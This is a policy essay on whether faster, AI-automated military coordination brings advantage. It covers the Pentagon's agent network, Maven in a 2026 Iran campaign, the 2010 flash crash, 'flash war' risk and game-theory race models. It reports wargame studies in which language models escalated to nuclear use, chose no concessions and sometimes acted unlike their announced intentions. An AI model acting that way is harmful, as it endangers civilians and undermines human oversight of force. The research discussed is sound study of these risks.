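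Even if the department's claim is true, software could still do much of the selecting. Before a commander chooses among three options, somebody has to notice that a report matters, decide which other systems to consult, judge which findings belong together, and discard the options not worth the commander's time. Staff officers have traditionally done this work. Under the announced design, agents would do much of it, so they would decide which tools to use, in what order and on whose output. The commander would still decide when to act on the result, but would not get to consider a column of trucks that the agents failed to flag unless someone else flagged it.

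MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes a network that will speed up tasks "that now require manual coordination across systems and teams", recommend courses of action, and keep people in "supervisory roles". Its first uses are to include military decision-making and predictive targeting. A commander could well approve each strike but only supervise the search that led to it.

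Agent Network is the closest thing in US military planning to the coordinator that the argument from machine-speed conflict predicts, because its agents may have to work out which of many systems to search. How much freedom they have is unclear from the announcement. An agent that reads a report, forms a theory and looks for evidence is much closer to a general agent than one that follows fixed rules, such as running the same five searches every minute.

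The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but the announcement gave no results. A published error rate would have to cover both the bad options the agents offered and the threats they missed, and missed threats are much harder to count. In May 2025 Hegseth also weakened the Pentagon's own ability to check by ordering its independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half.

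### The Iran campaign of 2026

The United States used Maven on its largest scale yet in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes its exact role as unclear.

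Early press reports focused on Anthropic's Claude. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, citing the Washington Post, describes the use of Claude with Maven to prioritise targets. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts that treat Claude as the system running operations, since it was one part of the larger Maven system. The press reports are much better evidence that Claude did bounded tasks, such as summarising reports for an analyst, than that it ran the campaign as a general agent.

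The number of targets is better documented. US Central Command counted 1,000 on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026). CSIS estimated that after three weeks the pace had settled at between 300 and 500 a day. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said that over 13,000 strikes had taken place "with AI assistance". That is about the number of targets in the whole campaign, so the speaker seems to have counted every strike as assisted. "AI assistance" could mean anything from proposing the target to retrieving a satellite image of it.

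RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI's part in the strikes obscure the deeper question of how much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed. But it also makes the doubtful claim that people could not have achieved the first day's tempo alone. In about a month in 2003, the US-led coalition used some 29,000 bombs and missiles against Iraq, with large staffs and no Maven. Several munitions may hit one target, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are of the same order. The attacker also chooses when a war starts, so its planners can prepare the target list months ahead. AI may have allowed a smaller staff to do the work, which would be an important saving, but that wouldn't show that people couldn't have kept the same pace without it.

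The totals also can't be used to work out how long people spent on each target, because staffs check many targets at once. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. If each target took four hours of staff time, 114 officers on 12-hour shifts could keep up. Even with only 20 people on duty at any time, day and night, they would have had an average of 84 minutes for each target. A military could therefore have checked targets carefully at this pace. Central Command said that people made the final decisions, but people can do that without enough time or information to decide well, as the Israeli officers' testimony about Lavender showed.

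The evidence on errors is also incomplete. Tech Brew cites US military tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024. The figure appears to come from a Bloomberg report that year, which said soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. The system has had two years to improve since then, and recognising an object is an early step that people and other sensors can check. The 60% figure is a reason for careful review, but it doesn't show what share of strikes hit the wrong thing.

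The gravest known error came on the first day, when a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether AI played any part in choosing the school. Time pressure would matter much more if software had proposed the site that morning than if planners had listed it before the war, when they would have had weeks to check it.

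In another case, people caught the error. CNN reported in September 2026 that an intelligence report from US Special Operations Command, written partly with AI, had claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when further investigation showed that the claim was false. There was time to check because ships move slowly. An automated coordinator that passed the report straight to the aircraft would have saved time the military didn't need to save, and would have risked a confrontation with China.

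### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced another new body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. Its job is to get more drones and other unmanned systems into the armed forces, not to hand decisions to machines, as its name might suggest. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the command the mission of working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The planners want a first working version by 1 October 2027 and are to discuss the command's powers with Congress before the end of 2026. The memo deals with career fields, purchasing authority and the choice of a commander.

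None of this changes who may approve an attack. The term "unmanned" covers both drones that a pilot steers by video and drones that pick their own targets. Over time the command could still add to the pressure to automate, because a force with 10,000 drones and 500 pilots needs software to coordinate most of them. The command could also buy drones that fly in formation on their own and wait for a person to assign the target.

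### China's command systems

China's official documents set out broad aims. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but admitted that China's armed forces, the PLA, had not finished mechanising and urgently needed better information systems. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, the PLA began in 2021 to discuss a concept for future operations called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. It would involve highly ambitious automated coordination, in which a network using AI and large amounts of data would find weak points in an enemy's forces and units from several services would then strike them together.

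The PLA has fielded a more ordinary system, the Integrated Command Platform. Earlier Pentagon reports say it lets units from different services share intelligence and lets commanders send orders to many units at once. Such a system passes information faster and provides a foundation for AI tools, but people can run it without AI.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence and surveillance were prominent among the purchases, and only a small part was for command and control. The public records leave out secret contracts and are now six years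 old.

Chinese researchers have reported striking laboratory results. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" at the PLA's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang that directs all the forces on its side in computer war games. It stands in for senior officers, who are too busy to play as many games as the researchers need, and it has no authority over real troops. In 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system based on the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Like the 400-fold figure from DASH-2, this measures how fast software produces answers, not how many of them an enemy would defeat.

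Chinese specialists are less confident than such claims suggest. Sam Bresnick, also at the Georgetown centre, reviewed dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The specialists worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing, and systems that officers couldn't trust. Some may exaggerate the problems to attract research money. But the US Air Force met the same weaknesses in Las Vegas, where the makers of the best tool had to tidy the data first.

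## When does faster coordination fail to bring an advantage?

Faster coordination fails to bring an advantage when a slower step elsewhere still delays the action, when nobody has settled what the action should achieve, or when the action is based on a false understanding of the situation. Two fast systems can also provoke each other and leave both sides worse off. Each of these points weakens the premise that the side with the faster cycle wins, but each has a reasonable reply.

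### Missiles, fuel and permission

Once a headquarters has chosen a target, it still needs a missile, the fuel to bring a launcher within range, and permission to fire. Suppose a force starts a month with 60 missiles and receives 10 more each day. Its staff can coordinate 20 strikes a day, and new software can coordinate 100. The force would use up its stock in six days with the staff coordinating, or in one day with the software. After that, it could fire only the 10 missiles that arrive each day. In either case, it would have fired 360 missiles after 30 days.

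American missile stocks could run down quickly in a war. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2023 that, in the centre's wargames of a conflict over Taiwan, the United States ran out of some long-range missiles in less than a week.

Finding out whether a strike worked also takes time. If a force fires one missile at each of 100 targets, and each missile has a 70% chance of destroying its target, about 30 targets will survive. If the force waits for pictures of the damage, it needs about 30 missiles for the second round, but if it fires again at once, it needs 100, and about 70 of them will go to targets it has already destroyed.

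Political permission can take even longer. During the Kosovo air war of 1999, NATO governments reviewed sensitive targets before aircraft could strike them. Even if software had planned those strikes in seconds, the aircraft would still have had to wait for the governments to finish their reviews.

The best reply is that timing can matter even if the total doesn't change. The software in the example fires 70 missiles on the first day, while the staff fires 20. If the targets are launchers about to fire, those extra 50 strikes could save a city or an airfield. Good coordination also saves missiles, since two units that don't know about each other may fire at the same target. The objection is weaker in cyber conflict because malicious software needs no fuel or resupply, though Maschmeyer's work shows that preparation in cyber conflict can take months.

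### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. Prediction here means using the information one has to fill in what is missing, and judgement means deciding what one wants and how bad each kind of mistake would be. They reason that because the two are used together, AI makes human judgement more valuable by making prediction easier, just as a fall in the price of printers raises the demand for paper.

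The ministry's rule for isolating servers shows why prediction isn't enough. Suppose the detector gives a probability p that an intruder is on a server, leaving an intruder there does harm L, and isolating a healthy server does harm C. Isolation makes sense when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C / (C + L). A threshold of 95% is therefore right only if wrongly isolating a server is 19 times as bad as leaving an intruder on it. That may be true of the server that schedules fuel, but surely not of one that holds the canteen menu. A better detector makes p more accurate, but someone still has to choose L and C, and may have to change them when a war starts.

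Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where the data are good and the aims are clear. Where the data are good but the aims are hard to settle, they recommend that people and machines work together. Where the aims are clear but the data are poor, they warn of premature automation. They expect AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction rather than rapid robotic wars, partly because enemies will attack the data that predictions depend on.

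Drawing on military doctrine, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) expect in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that automation will greatly speed up observing, orienting and acting, but that deciding will still need professional experience. They also worry that leaders who can watch a battle live will bypass their staffs and direct small units themselves. This would give more decisions to leaders, who already have the least time for each one.

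But people can make these judgements before a fight. As with Aegis, officers can set the rules in advance and let the ship apply them in seconds. The ministry could likewise decide beforehand how much each server is worth. This works as long as somebody has foreseen the situation. Some instructions are also harder to write as rules. Paul Scharre, who studied Aegis, told 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. He was unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

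### Fast decisions on a false picture

Boyd's loop depends on orientation, so a side that misreads the situation can repeat its mistake sooner by going faster. An enemy can encourage misreading with decoys. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that, according to Ukrainian officials, wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks.

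Suppose an enemy has 10 real launchers and 30 replicas, and an attacker with 40 missiles can't tell the real ones from the replicas. A scout needs six hours to discover that most of the destroyed targets are replicas. By then, a staff that fires one missile an hour will have wasted four or five. Software that fires one a minute will have wasted 30, but it will also have destroyed all 10 real launchers. Whether the faster attack was better depends on what the launchers would have done and what else the missiles were for.

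A Soviet early-warning system gave a much more dangerous false picture in September 1983, when it reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. By Scharre's account, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Ground radars detected nothing. Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but he felt that something was wrong and correctly reported a malfunction.

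Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains why AI might do badly at detecting a nuclear attack. Programmers would have to train the system on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones, and an adversary could hack or fool it. Governments that trusted it completely might also employ fewer watch officers, and those who remained might trust it too much to overrule it.

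Speed can help with orientation as well, if a force uses the time it saves to look again. Suppose a sensor identifies a target correctly 80% of the time. The majority result of three independent looks would be right about 90% of the time. Scharre sees a legitimate case for automation in nuclear early warning on similar grounds, because it could give leaders more time and better information. The looks have to be independent, however. If a wooden launcher fools a camera, three photographs from that camera will be no better than one, whereas Petrov benefited from checking a different kind of sensor.

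### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Two sides' systems can together produce a result that neither side wanted, even if each system has accurate data and does what its designers intended. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the findings that staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September.

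The trouble began with E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The crash then unfolded as follows:

1. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to supply 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.
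2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. They don't hold large positions for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts.
3. Their trading raised the total volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Prices fell by about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.
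4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

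The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, which explains much of the acceleration. If other computers passed an extra 10,000 contracts back and forth, the program would try to sell roughly 900 more, even though no new buyer had arrived. The program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but the volume came largely from traders reselling what they had just bought.

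The last fall before the pause was too fast for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, told a Senate committee that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of 1,100 contracts. In the three minutes after the pause, the price rose by more than 40 points.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices fell, so that people could check for bad data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms returned to manual trading but couldn't keep up, and many stopped trading completely. With few real offers left, some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Prices had mostly returned to normal by about 3:00.

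The fund gained no obvious advantage from selling quickly. In May 2010 it sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, many of them while its own selling was pushing the price down. An earlier sale of similar size, which combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours to reach the same number.

*The Flash Crash*, an academic study of the trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, though they are often blamed for it, and that they traded much as they had on the previous days. This makes the comparison with war more worrying, because the crash can be explained without a faulty machine or a reckless trader.

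### From a flash crash to a flash war

Scharre fears a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a fight before anyone can stop them. Suppose two navies send out armed drones with orders to answer any attack with twice the force. One drone fires by mistake, and each reply takes two seconds. The tenth reply comes 20 seconds after the first shot, with 1,024 drones firing. Each navy might have thought its rule sensible, because a strong reply should deter further attacks.

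Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators control flash crashes with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have nothing similar. He told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in war.

According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Michael Horowitz told a nuclear-security group that fighting at machine speed can let a country win a conflict faster but can also make it lose faster. He is concerned about the danger this creates before fighting begins. A government that expects to lose within hours has less reason to wait for a crisis to pass. It may attack first, or give machines more authority so that they can respond even if its leaders cannot.

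Horowitz also says there is too little evidence to measure how AI affects this risk. He thinks much depends on whether a nuclear state believes its weapons could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. A state that believes this is less likely to automate in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Awareness of the danger might also make governments more cautious.

War differs from markets in several ways, and the most important ones make war look worse. The exchange could stop every E-Mini trader at once because it owned the place where they traded, but no one has that control over a battlefield. A common halt helped in 2010, but when individual firms halted by themselves, they left the market without buyers and made some prices absurd. An army that stopped alone might similarly leave itself exposed, and its enemy might not stop. After the market closed, the exchanges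 and the brokerage industry's regulator also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, whereas military losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed.

Markets also tend to correct a crash, because investors can profit by buying shares when prices are far too low, and this pushes prices back up. In a conflict, a weakened enemy may instead attract more attacks.

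Other differences make a flash war less likely. A contract can change hands thousands of times without anyone moving it, but a drone has to fly to its target and may have only one missile. The 1,024 drones in the example would have to be in range already. A force can also limit how far its system may go. Two Phalanx guns on distant ships, for example, can't set off a war between them because neither can reach the other. These limits offer less protection in cyber conflict, where software can copy itself and spread around the world almost instantly.

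The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests giving military AI systems circuit breakers like those introduced after 2010. A navy could program its drones to stop after ten shots until an officer approved more. If both navies had done this, the imaginary fight would have ended early, but if only one had, its officer would have had to decide while the other side kept firing. Horowitz proposes that states agree to share information about incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Such an agreement couldn't stop an exchange that lasted 20 seconds, but it might keep the two governments from treating the result as a deliberate attack.

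### Wargames with language models

Research on how language models behave when they face each other in a crisis began in 2024 with Rivera and colleagues, whose simulated nations often escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used an earlier wargame design and found that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation. The tendency to escalate therefore depends partly on how people set up the model.

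*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. Three models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The 21 games, with 329 turns in all, covered seven scenarios, including a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

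Payne measured escalation on a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, each with a hidden score. Nuclear threats and displays began at 125, use of smaller "tactical" nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of attack on the enemy's homeland at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

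Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2 the most. Its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. If its six wins had been spread at random across those 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games about 3% of the time. But Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in the scenario may explain part of the change.

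Opponents also misread GPT-5.2 because of its earlier restraint. In one game, Claude's assessment of GPT-5.2 was reasonable until the deadline approached. On the second-to-last turn, Claude was far ahead and interpreted an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and told only the side that had made the move. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder. Gemini chose the third deliberately. These results support the concern that one side can mistake the other's accident for a decision, even when both systems reason at length.

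However, the experiment doesn't test machine speed. Deadlines were set in turns, not seconds, and no model lost because it responded too slowly. No people played, so the experiment can't show whether officials would have done better with the same instructions. Some of those instructions encouraged boldness, such as a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne does cite an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis, and says the models were significantly more aggressive.

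Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured harm to civilians instead of steps towards nuclear war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 took part in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models chose some civilian targets, but Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also scored each action by the civilian deaths it would be likely to cause, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The study had no group of officers as a baseline, and all three models are now old.

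The wording of the task can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages, as a move in a game between two fictional nations. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine would play when told it was an academic game. A model's choices in a wargame are therefore uncertain evidence of what it would do in a real headquarters, where the instructions, data and permitted actions would be different.

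### When speed does decide

Speed decides a contest when people can't respond in time, the available information is good enough to act on, and the loss from acting late can't be undone. A simple calculation shows why all three conditions matter. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, w the share of real attacks in which a person would respond too late, L the loss from a late response, and C the loss from acting on a false alarm. Assume that a person would catch every false alarm and that an automatic response would always work. Automation then helps if p × w × L is greater than (1 − p) × C.

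In the invented figures below, C is always 10.

| Situation | p | w | L | Loss avoided per alert | Cost of false alarms per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 90% | 50% | 100 | 45 | 1 |
| A person is nearly always in time | 90% | 1% | 100 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The picture is poor | 10% | 50% | 100 | 5 | 9 |
| The damage is easy to repair | 90% | 50% | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

A warship under missile attack with no friendly aircraft nearby meets all three conditions: it has little time to respond, it faces an irreversible loss, and it has good information about what it is tracking. The Patriot batteries of 2003 also had little time and faced an irreversible loss, but their information was poor. A company with offline backups can recover from many ransomware attacks, so it loses less by responding late.

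Nuclear warning is a harder case because acting on a false alarm could do as much harm as a real attack. If L and C were equal, automatic retaliation would be the better choice only when the warning was more than 50% likely to be real, even if a person would always respond too late. Petrov put the chance that his warning was real at 50%. A state whose missile submarines can survive a first strike has much less to lose by waiting. If waiting through a real attack did it a ninth as much harm as retaliating against a false one, the warning would have to be more than 90% likely to be real.

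## Does rivalry force a state to automate because its rival might?

Rivalry forces a state to automate only when being slower would harm it more than the accidents that automation brings. Otherwise, the state does better to keep people coordinating its AI tools, even after its rival has automated. Share traders facing rivals who might act first handed their quickest decisions to software. Nuclear powers also faced rivals who might act first but, with one partial exception, left the decision to launch with people.

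### A game between two states

The conditions are easiest to see in a small game, which is only an illustration with invented numbers. Two states each choose whether to keep coordination at human pace or automate it. If both keep it at human pace, each scores 0. A state that automates alone gains g from acting first, and a state left as the only slow side loses l. Automating costs c in accidents, whatever the rival does. If both automate, neither has an edge, and each pays a further k because two fast systems can provoke each other, as in the flash crash. The state's own scores are:

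| | Rival stays slow | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State stays slow | 0 | −l |
| State automates | g − c | −c − k |

Against a slow rival, a state should automate if g is greater than c. Against a fast one, it should automate if l is greater than c + k. A state can pass one test and fail the other, so there are four possible results. With c = 2 and k = 1, they look like this:

| g | l | Score for automating alone | Score for being the only slow side | Score if both automate | Result |
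|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | −5 | −3 | Both automate |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −5 | −3 | Each automates only if it expects the other to |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | −2.5 | −3 | One automates and the other yields |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | Neither automates |

When g is 4 and l is 5, each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does. So both automate and score −3, although they would have scored 0 if both had stayed slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument from machine-speed conflict rests on the assumption that states are in one. Neither state can rely much on the other's promise to stay slow, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

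If g is only 1, a state that automates alone scores −1, so two slow states have no reason to change. But a state that stays slow while its rival automates still loses 5. Let q be the chance that the rival automates. Automating then scores −1 − 2q on average and staying slow scores −5q, so automating is better once q exceeds one third. If each state thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will automate, both will automate and score −3, even though neither wants to get ahead of the other.

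When g is 4 and l is 2.5, the slow side loses 2.5, but it would lose 3 if it automated as well. This is a game of chicken, in which each state would like to automate first, and publicly, so that the other gives in. If both try this, they get the worst result. When g is 1 and l is 2, a state should keep its people in place even if it knows that its rival has automated.

The game treats automation as one choice for a whole military, whereas a real state chooses task by task. For some tasks, the rival's choice hardly matters. A warship's crew switches its Phalanx gun to automatic because the incoming missile is fast, whether a person or a machine ordered its launch. The ministry's rule for isolating its own servers also doesn't make another country less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states can escape much of this kind of rivalry when they can tell defensive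 preparations from offensive ones. A gun that reaches 1.5 kilometres is easy to recognise as defensive, but a coordinator that can find software flaws is much harder to classify, because a state can patch the same flaw at home or exploit it abroad.

### What published race models add

The closest published model is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than military coordination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far one state leads, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

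Roussel and colleagues also find four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, in "Preemption" both race, and in "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to. These correspond fairly well to three of the results above. In the fourth, "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This differs from chicken, in which either state might give way. The pressure on both to race is greatest when they are almost level.

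The models differ on who an accident harms. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a loss of control ruins both sides. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an earlier model, in which safe development is slower and more expensive and the risk falls on the developer who skips the precautions. Military accidents can be of either kind: a Patriot battery that shoots down its own side's aircraft harms its owner, while an accidental attack on a neighbour harms both states. Suppose that each state's accidents also lower the other state's score by 2. If both automate, each now scores −5 instead of −3. But each state has as much reason to automate as before, because it suffers from its rival's accidents whether or not it automates, and only the harm it would suffer from its own automation counts against automating.

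Rushing can increase that harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how races push developers to deploy systems before testing them properly. If haste raised c from 2 to 4.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above, a state facing a fast rival would score −5.5 by automating and −5 by staying slow, so it would do better to stay slow.

How long the rivalry lasts also matters. In *To regulate or not*, developers who ignore safety win out when the prize is close, but when it is far off, developers who are careful as long as others are can keep everyone safe. Military rivals also meet repeatedly, so each can threaten to automate later if the other does so now. But Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that such threats work only if the players are patient, expect to keep playing, and can see what the others do. He thinks AI fails these conditions and cites the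 drone war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. His paper is preliminary and was written with AI assistance. The example is weak because two armies already at war had little left to lose from mistrust, and the number of drones does not show who controls them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that states are in a prisoner's dilemma over general AI. They dispute that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and add that faster decisions leave leaders less time to use a hotline, a drawback that supporters of racing tend to leave out. In the game, a smaller advantage means a lower g and l, and less time for hotlines means a higher k. These changes all favour restraint. But a defence ministry cannot learn its own four numbers from any of the models, and the result depends almost entirely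 on them.

### How the Pentagon makes the comparison

Hegseth made the comparison without numbers in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo he signed on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He writes that officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". In the game's terms, he asserts that l is greater than c + k.

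His use of "alignment" is ambiguous. AI researchers use the word for getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, so he may be telling officials to tolerate software that sometimes does something else. In an office it can also mean agreement between departments, and much of the memo is about overruling departments that object.

The speed Hegseth demands is mostly speed of adoption. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) similarly describes the strategy as a bet that whoever learns and fields fastest will win. The memo does not by itself remove humans from the loop, since a military could install a new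 model every month and still have an officer approve every strike.

It does make removal more likely, because officials must send the deputy secretary monthly figures on how fast they deploy systems and how fast those systems work. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. The unclassified text doesn't require a similar count of accidents. Officials will therefore see any delays every month, but may not see the harm from moving too fast until something goes badly wrong.

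The same rule covers all seven of the strategy's leading projects, from Agent Network, which extends to "kill chain execution", to agents for office work. Those tasks have very different values of l and c, since delays in an expenses system don't lose battles and its mistakes don't kill anyone.

Hegseth writes that the United States is already ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that takes the dangers seriously has room to be careful. Hegseth draws the opposite conclusion, which is defensible if the US lead is only a few months, like the gap AISI found between closed and freely available models. Even a lead that short would leave time for several weeks of testing.

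The slogan has since spread. In the Department of War's official release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department's head of research, Emil Michael, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The Air Force then based its data and AI strategies on the "Speed Wins" priority, according to U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. Hegseth is more careful in his counter-drone memo, which leaves commanders to weigh delay against the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov.

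US targeting doctrine comes closest to stating the argument from machine-speed conflict outright. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. In a chapter about the future, the revised doctrine forecasts that the speed of future war, together with adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for the results. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not explain which decisions are critical.

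### What a state can see of its rival

American officials also make claims about what rivals have already done. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump writes that competitors have deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gives no example. He also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI and its uses. He may have secret evidence, but the order suggests that the government wants to know much more about foreign AI than it does now.

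It is hard for a state to find out whether its rival has automated, because the difference between a slow coordinator and an automated one may be a software setting. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not whether software waits for an officer's approval. Even inspectors who saw the approval button would not learn how long officers read before pressing it, or whether their commander would switch it off on the first day of a war.

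Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both may enter a war expecting to win. They also lack a shared vocabulary. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Two defence ministries could both truthfully claim that a human is in the loop when one has a colonel approve each target and the other has a colonel approve a day's list of targets.

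Poor evidence is most dangerous when each state would stay slow if it trusted the other. Suppose a state thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival has dropped the human check, and then learns that the rival has bought software to link its sensors and weapons. A rival that had dropped the check would certainly need such software, but there is a 60% chance that a rival that had kept the check would buy it too. The news should raise the state's estimate only to about 36%, but that is above the game's threshold of one third, so the state automates. The rival now sees the state buying the same software and makes the same calculation, but this time the state really has dropped the check.

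Better information doesn't always help. In chicken, a state that learns its rival is still slow has a reason to automate first. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would automate regardless of what it learned about its rival. In an early race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which Roussel and colleagues build on, developers who know too much about each other's progress take more risks with safety. Inspections would be most useful to two states that both prefer restraint and need only reassurance.

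### The race for speed in share trading

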